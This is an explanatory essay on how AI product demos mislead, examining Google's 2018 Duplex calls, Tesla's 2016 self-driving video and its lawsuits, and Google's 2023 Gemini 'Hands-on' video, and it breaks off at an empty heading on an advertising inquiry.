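# Edited and staged AI product demos: Duplex, Tesla, Gemini and Devin

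## How a demo can mislead, and the Google Duplex phone calls of 2018

A product demo is a company's live or recorded demonstration of what its product can do. AI companies often show a demo months before anyone outside the company can use the system, so at first the demo is most of the public evidence about it. Four of these demos led to well-known disputes: the phone calls Google played in 2018 to introduce Duplex, Tesla's 2016 self-driving video, Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video of December 2023, and Cognition's 2024 video of its coding agent Devin doing a job from the freelancing site Upwork.

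A demo can depart from what it implies at six points:

- The input. The system may have received a different prompt (the text, images or other material a model works from) than the one viewers think they see.
- The setting. Staff may have prepared the room, the route or the data, or briefed the people who take part.
- Selection. The company records many takes, meaning single attempts at the task, and shows the ones that worked.
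- Editing. Someone cuts, shortens or speeds up the recording, or gives it new sound.
- Human intervention. A person takes over or corrects the system partway through.
- The accompanying words. A caption, a narrator or an executive on a stage claims more than the recording supports, or leaves out how the company made it.

Critics often confuse edited demos with staged ones. An edited demo was altered after recording, but it may still show real performance. Cutting a long wait on hold, for example, does not change what the system did. People stage a demo by arranging things beforehand so that the system appears to do something it could not do under the conditions implied. An odd jump in the sound is good evidence of editing but very weak evidence of staging. Showing that a demo was staged takes some knowledge of what happened before or during the recording.

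A demo can also mislead through selection, without any editing or staging. Suppose a system succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. If the company records ten takes, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the probability of two or more is about 62%. Both figures are lower if the failures share a cause, because extra takes then help less. A successful take shows that the system can succeed under those conditions, which can be a real achievement if nobody has managed it before. But viewers can't work out how often the system succeeds without knowing how many takes were recorded.

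### Two recordings and a "real salon"

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced Duplex on 8 May 2018 at Google I/O, its yearly developer conference. Duplex telephones a business for a user and talks to whoever answers. Pichai's example was a user who wants a haircut on Tuesday between 10 and noon. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he told the audience they would hear Google's Assistant "actually calling a real salon", played a recording, and then said, "That was a real call you just heard." In the recording, a woman at the salon answered, the system asked for an appointment for "a client", and they agreed on a time.

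The restaurant recording was the more impressive because the system coped when the call went wrong. In the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person*, the system asks for a table on Wednesday the 7th, and the hostess mistakes the seven for the size of the party. The system corrects the number to four. She explains that the restaurant takes reservations only for five or more, and that four people can just come. The system asks how long the wait usually is, and when she says Wednesdays are not too busy, it thanks her and ends the call without a booking.

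Pichai said Google had "many of these examples". The World Economic Forum's article said the company had therefore probably cherry-picked the two recordings from many tests. Pichai did not say how many calls had failed.

Google published a fuller account the same day in *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), a post on its research blog. The post described the recordings as conversations between "a fully automatic computer system and real businesses", but said that Duplex could talk only within narrow domains in which Google had trained it deeply. Duplex completed "the majority of its tasks" alone, which could mean anything from 51% to 99%, and when it recognised a task it could not finish, it signalled to a human operator who could. In a new domain, operators listened to the calls as they happened and could steer the system until its work was good enough. Pichai had not told his audience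 about the operators.

Much of the public reaction was about whether a machine that says "um" should tell people it is a machine. Within two days, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

### What Axios heard

Doubts about the recordings themselves began within the week. On 11 May, John Gruber (2018), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, asked why Google had only played recordings and where the people who had spoken with Duplex were. Without them, Gruber argued, nobody could tell the presentation from a fraud. Miessler (2018), in *John Gruber Wrong About the Duplex Demo*, replied that a live call on stage is a foolish risk, because the business might not answer or the line might be bad, and even a 5% chance of failure could ruin the reputation of a product that works. That is a fair defence of playing recordings at a keynote, but it doesn't explain why Google let no reporter try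 the system afterwards, which was Gruber's other complaint.

The most careful questions came from a news site. Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* gave three grounds for doubt:

- Neither business gave its name on answering. The salon opened with "Hello, how can I help you?" and the restaurant with "Hi, may I help you?"
- Neither recording seemed to have any background noise, such as hair dryers or plates.
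- Neither business asked for a phone number or any other contact details.

To check, Axios reporters then called over two dozen salons and restaurants, including some in Mountain View, where Google is based. Every business gave its name immediately, and most, but not all, had audible background noise.

The strongest of these grounds is that neither business gave its name when it answered. Axios found no business that answered without its name, and even if one in ten did, two such calls in a row would happen only about once in a hundred times. The other grounds are weaker. Some of the businesses Axios called were quiet, which makes the lack of background noise less suspicious. The restaurant took no booking, so it had no reason to ask for contact details; only the salon's failure to ask is odd.

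Axios asked Google to name the two businesses so it could verify that they existed and that nobody had planned the calls in advance. A Google spokeswoman declined, even though Axios offered a written guarantee not to publish the names. Axios also asked whether Google had edited either call, "even perhaps just cutting the second or two" in which the business identifies itself. The spokeswoman promised to check but didn't provide an answer. Axios sent a second message, copied to a colleague, and received only another promise. After more than a day, Axios published its story, concluding that Google might have the assistant it showed, might nearly have it, or might have staged part of the demo.

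Android Authority's *Were those Google Duplex AI calls edited or faked?* (2018) considered two explanations. Google might have trimmed the calls lightly to remove identifying details, or an employee might have played the part of the salon worker. Using an employee would also have resolved a legal question, since California requires both parties to consent to the recording of a call and nobody on the recordings asks for consent. The article rightly called this speculation.

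### Hong's Gourmet, and the cut

The research post ended with a photograph of Yaniv Leviathan, who led the project, and Matan Kalman, an engineering manager, at a restaurant table. The caption said Duplex had booked the meal. Gruber (2018) asked Twitter followers whether anyone recognised the restaurant. Twenty-two minutes later, a reader identified it as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California. The clues were the bench, the wall, the picture on it and the sign of a neighbouring sushi bar reflected in the picture's glass.

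Jack Morse, a reporter at the news site Mashable, telephoned the restaurant, and an employee named Victor said that the AI had made the reservation. Morse asked whether Google had warned the restaurant in advance, and Victor replied, "No, of course no." When Morse asked for confirmation again, Victor said he had to go and hung up. PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* reports a second conversation, in which Victor again confirmed the call and added that Google had told him it would keep the restaurant's name private.

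Mashable presented this as the answer to the mystery of the keynote, and PhoneArena also described Hong's as the restaurant in the demo, but Gruber pointed out in *Linked List* (2018) that it was not. The restaurant call that Pichai played ended without a reservation, while the booking at Hong's was made in a separate call, with its own recording on the blog. Victor's account suggests that by the spring of 2018 Duplex could call a real restaurant unannounced and book a table, which makes it less likely that Google staged the keynote calls, since it had less need to. Victor had no information about the two calls that Axios questioned.

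The best evidence on those calls is one sentence in Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*, an article mostly about a staff meeting where Google executives gave employees a full demonstration. One unnamed person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google had edited "some of the recordings" to protect the businesses' identity. A Google spokesman declined to comment. Other outlets made the claim sound more certain when they repeated it. PhoneArena, for example, wrote that Bloomberg had reported that Google edited the calls to hide the names of the salon and the restaurant, which is more than the source had said.

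If the source was right, Axios had noticed a real gap in the greeting, and someone had probably edited out a name. Such an edit would leave the rest of the conversation intact, so it explains the strongest of the three grounds for suspicion without any staging, and no evidence of staging has emerged since. Google could also have produced the same gap by selecting recordings in which nobody happened to say a name.

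Google did not identify the salon or the restaurant in the two recordings that Pichai played on stage. Nobody outside the company has established which recordings Google edited, what it removed, whether the two businesses knew about the calls beforehand, or how many takes Google recorded to get those two. Google could have settled most of these questions in May by naming the two businesses in confidence.

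### Reporters pick up the phone

In late June, Google did what Gruber had asked for. It took over two restaurants for a day, Thep Thai in New York and Oren's Hummus Shop in Mountain View, and had reporters play the staff who take reservations (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2018). Scott Huffman, the Assistant's vice president of engineering, conceded to CNN that the May demo "maybe made it look a little too polished" (quoted in Gruber, 2018).

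The setting was still Google's. The reporters knew who was calling, and the company did not let them record. But they could say whatever they liked to the machine, and they heard its failures along with its successes, which removes most of the room for selection. One trial came close to a replication. The reporter for Engadget (2018) refused a table for four on the ground that the restaurant took reservations only for five or more, and Duplex answered by asking about the wait. That was the very move that had impressed people in May, now live and against a stranger. (Told next that Fridays were breakfast food only, the system went silent.)

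Human operators stepped in after other Duplex calls ran into trouble. Lauren Goode of Wired asked about allergies, and Duplex answered "7:30". She offered 7:45 and then asked about a high chair. Duplex got stuck, and another voice finished the booking. Goode assumed that the second voice was also a machine until a Google product manager said it was a person. When an Associated Press reporter objected to the call being recorded, Duplex promised a call back on an unrecorded line, and a human operator called within minutes, according to Nakashima (2018) in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*.

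Nakashima also reports that Duplex completed its tasks without human intervention four times out of five, a figure Google had not given in the keynote. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* likewise reports that operators stepped in on one call in five. At that rate, two consecutive calls would both succeed 64% of the time, so if Duplex was already that good in May, Google would not have had to discard many takes. Gruber thought 80% was a good average for a demo but untenable for a product at Google's scale, because of the number of operators it would need. Nick Fox, the Google vice president in charge of product and design for the Assistant, placed Duplex "somewhere between technology demo and product".

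The haircut call was not tested in this way, because Google did not demonstrate salon bookings to the press in June and gave no firm date for them. The restaurant recording therefore has decent independent support. The only support for the salon recording, which Pichai called "real" when he introduced it, is Google's own account and what can be inferred from the restaurant recording.

### Who was making the calls in 2019

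In November 2018, Google released Duplex to a small group of Pixel phone owners in four American cities. VentureBeat filmed what it believed was one of the first real-world Duplex calls and published a column on how human the voice sounded. Google then explained that a person had made the entire call as part of a "manual baseline", but said that a majority of calls were automated.

Six months later The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) put figures on this. Google told the newspaper that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a person, and that a person intervened in about 15% of those that started with the automated system. The reporters tried the service on more than a dozen restaurants and got four bookings. People made three of them, including a man with an Irish accent who laughed when a waiter asked whether he was a robot. The automated system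 handled the fourth well. It repeated the date and the size of the party, and when the manager asked whether there would be children, it replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure.

In the newspaper's wording, the 15% is a share of the calls that the machine began. Of every 100 calls, the machine therefore began 75, handed over about 11, and completed about 64 alone (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375). Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* gave the 15% without specifying which calls, and a reader who takes it as a share of all calls gets 60% (100 − 25 − 15). The first reading is better because it follows the original wording, and SlashGear's *Google Duplex Often Uses Humans To Make Its Calls* (2019) gives the same reading. Under either reading, people took part in more than a third of the calls.

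The newspaper's own tally of three in four sounds much worse, but the sample was small. If people placed a random quarter of all calls, three or more out of four would come up about 5% of the time. The sample was also not random, since two of the three calls went to the same Tibetan restaurant. A Google product manager suggested that the company lacked signals that the restaurant took reservations at all. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019) lists other reasons a person might handle a call: a name that looked like a prank, a phone number from outside the United States, or a restaurant inside a hotel. Google told the same site that bots conducted roughly 75% of calls, a figure that seems to include calls in which a person later had to step in.

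Duplex may have improved a little after June 2018, when it finished 80% of the calls it began without human help. A year later it finished about 85%, if Google counted the same way both times. The larger departure from the demo was that people placed a quarter of the calls. Jerry Kaplan, who lectured on artificial intelligence at Stanford, compared these human callers to the footnotes in a television advertisement, which "contradict the marketing message". The comparison is apt because Google did disclose human involvement on the day of the keynote, but on a research blog that far fewer people would see. The post covered operators who take over difficult calls, but not people who would place ordinary calls from start to finish.

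### Automated calls in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, Gruber wrote that he was not holding his breath for Duplex to ever book a table at just any establishment. Gruber (2021) repeated the line and added that Duplex had apparently launched, though it was unclear how often the AI made the call rather than a human operator.

In July 2025 Google announced in *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* that Search could now telephone local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, to ask about prices and availability for the user. The rollout covered 45 American states, according to PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search*. The calls still ran on Duplex, now combined with Google's Gemini model. They begin by disclosing that the caller is an AI, and businesses can opt out, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Can Now Make AI Calls to Local Businesses*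 (2025). In March 2026 Google's help page offered the feature in English to signed-in users over 18 in the United States. By June the page listed hair salons, car maintenance, phone repair and pet grooming, and it described the feature as contacting several businesses to check availability and prices. This is a more modest task than booking a haircut, which Pichai's audience heard Duplex do in 2018.

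## Tesla's 2016 self-driving video and the testimony about it

Tesla published its video a year and a half before Google played the Duplex calls, but most of the dispute about it came years later. The evidence is far better than in the Duplex case. It includes sworn testimony from an engineer who helped make the video and emails from the chief executive who ordered it.

Tesla released the video in October 2016 with an announcement that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, and that software updates would supply the rest later. In the video, a Model X with a man in the driver's seat drives from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters, then in Palo Alto, and parks. Fortune (2023) describes "nearly four minutes of edited footage", set to the Rolling Stones' "Paint It Black". Before the drive starts, viewers read that the person in the driver's seat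 "is only there for legal reasons", that "He is not doing anything" and that "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter, writing "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)" and adding that the car went through city streets and along a highway and then found a parking spot.

Nobody could buy a car that did this. Tesla's customers had Autopilot, which helps with steering, braking, speed and lane changes while the driver keeps watching the road.

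### How the evidence came out

The first clue was in Tesla's public filing with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Companies that test self-driving cars in the state report their "disengagements", when the automated mode fails or the driver takes over. Tesla's report for 2016 listed a burst of them just before the video came out. According to Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* (2023), the site had reported in 2017 that Tesla ran a set route many times to get one drive without a disengagement.

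In December 2021 The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with 19 anonymous former Tesla employees. The Drive's *Former Tesla Employees Say 2016 'Full Self-Driving' Video Was Staged* summarises what they said about the video. Two former Autopilot engineers said Tesla had charted the route and mapped it in 3D before the drive. Three people who had worked on the video said the car hit a roadside barrier on Tesla's property during filming and needed repairs. Two former employees said Sterling Anderson, who then ran Autopilot, had warned the marketing team against calling the system "autonomous" or "self-driving" because the words could mislead people. Neither Musk nor a senior Tesla lawyer replied to the newspaper's questions.

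Ashok Elluswamy, who was a software engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016 and later became its director of software, confirmed most of this in a 2022 deposition (sworn questioning before a trial). The deposition was part of a lawsuit by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed in Mountain View. Reuters first reported the testimony in January 2023, in a story that KSL ran as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. Elluswamy said that the team had mapped the route, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a car had crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot. Asked whether the video showed how Autopilot performed in cars sold at the time, he answered, "It does not." He sat in the back seat during filming, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*.

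Reuters opened its report by saying that, according to the testimony, Tesla had staged the video. "Staged" seems to be the reporters' word, because it doesn't appear in any passage that Reuters or Zeus News quoted from Elluswamy. Reuters dates his testimony to July 2022, while Zeus News, whose article draws on a partly redacted transcript, dates it to June.

Musk's emails surfaced two days after the Reuters report. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) describes a message Musk sent to the Autopilot team after 2 a.m., about a week before the announcement, stressing the importance of the demonstration drive. Musk told the engineers they could "hardcode some of it". He also dictated the video's opening text.

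### The map, the code and the fence

A 3D map made in advance gives a car's software the positions of lanes, junctions and traffic lights. The car still has to locate itself, read the colour of each light and avoid other traffic, but it doesn't have to work out the road layout from its cameras while driving. Many companies openly use such maps. In 2021, according to The Drive, General Motors allowed its hands-free Super Cruise system only on highways it had mapped with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

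The cars Tesla was selling relied on cameras and, at the time, radar, and had no 3D maps to follow. They did not use lidar, which Musk has called "a fool's errand". A successful drive along a mapped route is therefore weak evidence that the cars in the announcement could handle the unmapped roads they would have to drive on.

Hard-coding raises a similar problem. Hard-coding a behaviour means writing the answer for one case into a program instead of having the program work it out. For instance, an engineer could instruct a car to slow to 15 miles an hour at one bend. The car would then take that bend well every time but be no better at any other. *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* (Stumpf, 2023) reports that Musk meant proper versions of some of the hard-coded features to reach customers' cars later. Hard-coding features first is a common way to build a prototype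 quickly. But the email shows only that Musk gave permission to hard-code, and it is not publicly known which parts of the drive, if any, the engineers hard-coded.

Even with the map, the car often failed. According to The Drive's figures from the California filing, Tesla drove 550 miles in automated mode in 2016, 530 of them in October, and had 182 disengagements, 97% of them between 14 and 17 October. Electrek reports 168 disengagements in total. The dates fit the emails well. Musk wrote about a week before the announcement on 19 October, and the team then spent four days driving and taking over, with an average of 2.94 miles between disengagements.

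The average disengagement rate gives a rough estimate of how hard it was to record a clean take. Electrek described the drive in the video as "a few miles". If it was six miles, and disengagements came at random once every 2.94 miles on average, a single run would have had about a 13% chance of avoiding them (e^(−6/2.94) ≈ 0.13), and 20 runs would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one clean one. The real odds were surely different, because failures cluster at difficult junctions and some of the disengagements may have happened elsewhere. But the estimate is consistent with Elluswamy's testimony that the team needed several takes.

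The crash happened during a separate part of the demonstration, when the team was trying to show that the Model X could park itself with nobody in the driver's seat. A test car drove into a fence in Tesla's parking lot. This is presumably the accident that the former employees had described to The New York Times, although they remembered a roadside barrier. The video gave no sign of the crash.

It is less clear how much Tesla edited the footage. Electrek calls the video "unedited", which contradicts Fortune's description. This matters because an editor could combine the good parts of several imperfect drives into one that looks perfect. The testimony suggests that the video shows a single run, since Zeus News reports that the team kept going until it completed a run without anyone needing to intervene. Tesla could prove this by releasing the whole recording of that run.

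### "What was possible to build"

Elluswamy defended the video in his deposition, saying that its intent was "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" and that it portrayed "what was possible to build into the system". By this account, the video was close to a concept video, which shows what a product might do one day.

Electrek, which thinks the press treated Tesla unfairly, makes the best case for the company. The car in the video did drive itself along the route. It needed custom software and a map, but Tesla "never claimed otherwise", and anyone who read the California filing could have known since 2017 about the repeated attempts. Fortune's comparison with the truck maker Nikola actually helps Tesla. Nikola filmed a truck rolling down a hill and let viewers think it was moving under its own power, whereas Tesla's car could do what viewers saw it do, at least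 on that road and that day. Tesla had also said in its announcement that the software would come later, so people who followed the news closely knew they could not yet buy a car like the one in the video.

But the words Tesla put on the screen don't fit the defence, because they are in the present tense and don't mention a prototype, a map or a future version. "The car is driving itself" can pass as true of the final take, but the statement that the man was there only "for legal reasons" can't, because he was there to take over when the car needed it, which happened repeatedly, as a reader pointed out in the top comment under Electrek's article. Musk's tweet went further than the opening text because it described what a "Tesla" does rather than what one prepared car had done.

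Musk's emails are the strongest evidence against the defence. In them, he assured the team that he would present the drive as what the car "will" be able to do, not what it could already do. So he understood the distinction that Elluswamy drew six years later and promised to explain it to the public, but he then dictated an opening text that left it out, though Tesla could easily have added the word "prototype".

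The announcement could offset this only briefly. Tesla still had the video on its website in January 2023, and someone who found it there years later would have seen the claim without the original news coverage. Andrew McDevitt, the lawyer who questioned Elluswamy for Huang's family, told Reuters that it was "obviously misleading to feature that video without any disclaimer or asterisk".

Whether Tesla "staged" the video depends on what conditions the video implied. The drive was real as a demonstration that a specially prepared car could manage this route. But most people would read Musk's tweet as claiming that a Tesla could drive itself through a town without such preparation. The car could not do that, and the map and custom software made it appear that it could. "Staged" is therefore a fair word for the reporters to use, even though the witness doesn't seem to have used it.

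### Three lawsuits

A jury might have heard the deposition in the Huang case. In April 2023, the judge ordered Musk to give a short deposition of his own after Tesla's lawyers argued that recordings of him praising Autopilot might be deepfakes, Fortune (2023) reported. Federal investigators had found that Huang was playing a game on his phone when he crashed. Tesla settled with the family on the eve of the trial for an undisclosed sum.

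Reid Scott, a Florida trial judge, was the first to write about the video at any length, in a lawsuit over the death of Jeremy Banner. Banner died in 2019 when his Model 3, with Autopilot on, drove under the trailer of a truck crossing the road. In November 2023, Scott allowed Banner's widow to seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish a defendant. Insurance Journal reported his finding that Musk and Tesla's engineers could reasonably be thought "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect crossing traffic. Scott wrote that the 2016 video lacked "any indication that the video is aspirational" and that it showed situations "not dissimilar" to the one Banner had met, according to InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*.

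An appeals court reversed Scott's order in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Kuntz (2025) based the decision on Florida's standard for punitive damages, which requires the same degree of negligence as a conviction for criminal manslaughter. Kuntz found no evidence in the record that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to kill or seriously injure people. The features met industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing them. Banner had to accept such a warning on his car's screen before he could use the steering feature, and he had declined to buy the option that promised full self-driving when it became available.

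Kuntz did not mention the video. He noted that Scott had relied partly on misleading advertising, but he did not examine that point separately. He wrote that the law could not hold Tesla responsible for leaving out technology that nobody had yet built and that the company "did not advertise". Scott had thought the video advertised something quite similar, and Kuntz did not explain why he was wrong. The ruling was a clear win for Tesla on punitive damages, but it did not settle whether the video had misled people.

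Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented Tesla in the appeal, has since described the company's statements in the Banner case as "aspirational", although Scott found no sign in the video that it was aspirational. The firm, which is not a neutral source, also says the statements "have since proven true".

Tesla lost the third case, but the video's part in it was small at most. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In June 2025 federal judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial in a 70-page opinion that mentions the "Paint It Black" video, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*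 notes. Her decision on the alleged defects concerned the car's design. A jury could find that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, or that the system did too little to check that they were paying attention.

In August the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). It awarded $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

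It is unclear whether the jurors saw the video. They heard some of Musk's statements about Autopilot, which Tesla (2025) later argued in a motion that the judge should have excluded. In the same motion, Tesla wrote that Bloom had agreed that its marketing was not relevant to punitive damages. If that is accurate, the $200 million was not meant as a penalty for the video. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Fortune, 2025), but that does not show where his trust came from.

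Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla was expected to appeal.

### What Tesla went on to build

Elluswamy defended the video partly by claiming that Tesla could build what viewers saw. He was largely right about this, although it took much longer than Musk had suggested. Around the time of the video, Musk said Tesla was aiming for a driverless coast-to-coast trip by the end of 2017. The company missed that date and did not make the trip in 2018 either. By January 2023, Electrek thought that an ordinary Tesla with the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could complete the Menlo Park route, but it did not describe anyone trying it.

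At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing the United States in a Model 3 without taking over from the software. This is far more than the 2016 car could do, and his car was one that customers can buy. But he supervised the whole way, as Tesla requires, and one successful trip can't show how often other drivers would need to intervene.

Tesla's promise about the hardware has held up worse. The company said in 2016 that its new cars already had everything they needed except software. By December 2021 it was offering free upgrades to cars sold with that generation of equipment, according to The Drive. In January 2025 Musk conceded to investors that Tesla would also have to replace the computer in the generation of cars that followed, for owners who had paid for Full Self-Driving. That August a federal judge in California certified a class action by customers over Tesla's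 hardware claims, based on company statements other than the video.

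## Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video of December 2023

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 and released a video with them, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". A multimodal model can take in several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound, so a user can show it a photograph and ask a question about it. The video appeared to show Gemini doing much more, watching and listening to a person in real time. On the left of the screen, a pair of hands draws, plays games and does tricks on a table. Gemini's comments appear on the right, and a synthetic voice reads them out. The person asks questions aloud and the answers come at once.

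OpenAI had put Google under pressure by releasing ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Google presented Gemini as the first true rival to GPT-4. Google's share price rose 5% after the announcement, according to Assembly, a trade magazine that reprinted Ars Technica's report on the video.

### Stills and typed prompts

Within a day, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson reported that the conversation had not taken place. A Google spokesperson told Olson that the company had first filmed the footage and then prompted Gemini "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". According to Assembly, Google's researchers picked the best exchanges and edited them together with the voices.

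If Google always filmed first and prompted afterwards, the person on screen cannot have been reacting to Gemini, though the video gives that impression. In one scene, Gemini gives an uncertain answer about what a rubber duck is made of, then answers correctly after the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the model was given a still picture of the duck and a question about the material, then a typed message explaining that the duck squeaks when squeezed.

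Google had published some of the prompts itself on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog, goes through several of the video's tasks and shows the pictures and text that the model received.

Rock-paper-scissors is the clearest example. At 2:45 in the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures, and the voice quickly says, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!" In the post, Chen first gives Gemini a photograph of each gesture separately, and it doesn't recognise the game. It describes the open hand correctly, takes the fist for someone knocking on a wooden door, and reads the two fingers as the number two. A person who saw only one of these pictures might not think of the game either. Chen then supplies all three pictures together and types, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." Gemini then answers, "You're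 playing rock, paper, scissors."

Gemini needed more help with the cup trick. In the video, someone shuffles cups with a ball of paper under one of them, and Gemini seems to follow the ball by watching. In the post, Chen numbers the three positions and tells the model where the ball starts, in the form "empty, empty, ball". Chen then gives two worked examples, each with pictures of a swap, the numbers of the two cups that changed places, and the ball's new position. For the third swap, Chen supplies only the pictures, and Gemini correctly identifies the swapped cups and the ball's position.

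This is a weak test, because three cups allow only three different swaps and Chen had already used the other two as examples. A model that guessed the remaining swap would have been right without using the pictures. Chen also admits that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes causes errors.

The prompts in other scenes also differ from those in the post. In the video, the person asks whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and the Earth are in the correct order, while the prompt in the post adds, "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." In another scene, the person puts down a world map and asks for a game idea, and Gemini seems to invent a game where the player hears a clue and points to a country. In the post, Chen gives Gemini the rules of this game, along with an example of a wrong guess and a right one.

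The BBC concluded that Gemini had not invented the game. That is the natural reading of the post, but Chen promised only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so Google may also have run a session in which Gemini came up with the idea. Google could settle the question by publishing the full prompts for every scene.

### Why the real task was easier

Whoever chooses the frames does part of the model's task. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 150 in five seconds, and many show the hand between gestures. Someone who picks out three has already decided which moments matter and that they belong together. A model processing a live feed would have to make those decisions itself and also determine when it had seen enough to respond.

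Gemini had just interpreted the gestures as a knock and a number, and the hint "it's a game" ruled out both. The hint also left few possible answers, because few games use a flat hand, a fist and two fingers.

Removing delay is different because it doesn't change the answer, but a live assistant has to answer before the hands move on to something else, and the typed sessions had no such deadline. According to Assembly, large models in late 2023 needed so much computing power for still images and text that interpreting video in real time was largely impractical. This was one of the clues that made AI experts suspicious.

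### The notes on the video and the post behind it

The video opens with a text card, which Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* transcribes, saying that Google had been capturing footage to test Gemini and "showing it a series of images". This is literally true, but the phrase also fits the moving video that viewers then see, and the card doesn't mention typed prompts.

A second note on screen reads "Sequences shortened throughout", according to the law firm Kelley Drye. The description under the YouTube video, which viewers had to click "more" to read, says that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". These notes disclose that Gemini was slower and wordier than it appears in the video, but not that the actual interaction involved no speech or live video. They may even have strengthened the false impression by implying that a real conversation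 had been shortened. Pixel Envy interpreted them this way, expecting "a real experience albeit sped up".

The developer post, which Google linked to from the same description, discloses far more, including the hints and some failures. But it never states outright that the spoken exchange was a reconstruction, so readers have to infer this from the examples. TechCrunch noticed that the post also doesn't explain the video's opening sequence, in which Gemini comments on a duck as someone draws it.

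Google also did not say which model it had used. Olson thought it was probably Gemini Ultra, the largest version, which the public could not yet try. Google's chatbot, Bard, ran on the weaker Gemini Pro, so viewers who then tried Bard were probably using a different model from the one in the video.

### "Completely real"

Olson's main complaint was that Google had seemed to promise "a smooth voice conversation" with a model that was watching events as they happened. One Google employee said the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results from Gemini, and others made jokes and memes about it, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), which draws on reports by Bloomberg and The Information.

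Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, wrote that he couldn't stop thinking about the demo and wondered whether a Gemini 2.0 might attend board meetings within a year and contribute to the discussion. The software engineer Grady Booch replied, "You've been deceived, Chris".

Google largely defended the video. One spokesperson told reporters that the user's voiceover consisted of "real excerpts from the actual prompts", and another asked TechCrunch to change a headline that called the video faked. When asked about the video at a conference on 11 December, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google Assistant and Bard, said, "The video is completely real." Hsiao added that all the prompts and responses were real and that Google had shortened parts for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

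Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, likewise wrote on X that every prompt and output was real, though "shortened for brevity". But he also wrote that the video "illustrates what the multimodal user experiences built with Gemini could look like" and that Google had made it "to inspire developers". This is close to the concept-video defence that Tesla's engineer had offered, and it fits badly with the title "Hands-on", which normally means a recording of someone using a product.

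There is no good reason to doubt that Gemini produced the answers, and TechCrunch, the harshest critic, accepted that it apparently had. But a genuine excerpt can still omit the part of the prompt that helped the model. In the rock-paper-scissors scene the person says nothing, so a promise about the voiceover doesn't apply to the typed hint. The answers can fairly be called real, but most viewers were impressed by how Gemini seemed to produce them: from live video and speech, with no help and no delay.

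Vinyals gave better evidence than the other defenders by posting a recording of Gemini in a developer tool. In it, Gemini answered the planets question without the hint about distance from the Sun. However, an earlier instruction had told it that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects in the picture, so some of the help had moved from the question to the instruction. The recording still supports the more modest claim that Gemini could answer questions about pictures well. Assembly rated it roughly equal to GPT-4's image-reading version at this.

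Google staged the video, even if every answer in it is authentic. The company arranged stills, typed prompts and voices so that Gemini appeared to hold a live conversation, which it could not do at the time as far as anyone outside Google could establish. The BBC's word, "edited", is too weak for this. TechCrunch suggested an easy remedy, an opening line calling the video a stylised representation of tests that Google's researchers had run.

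### The advertising inquiry

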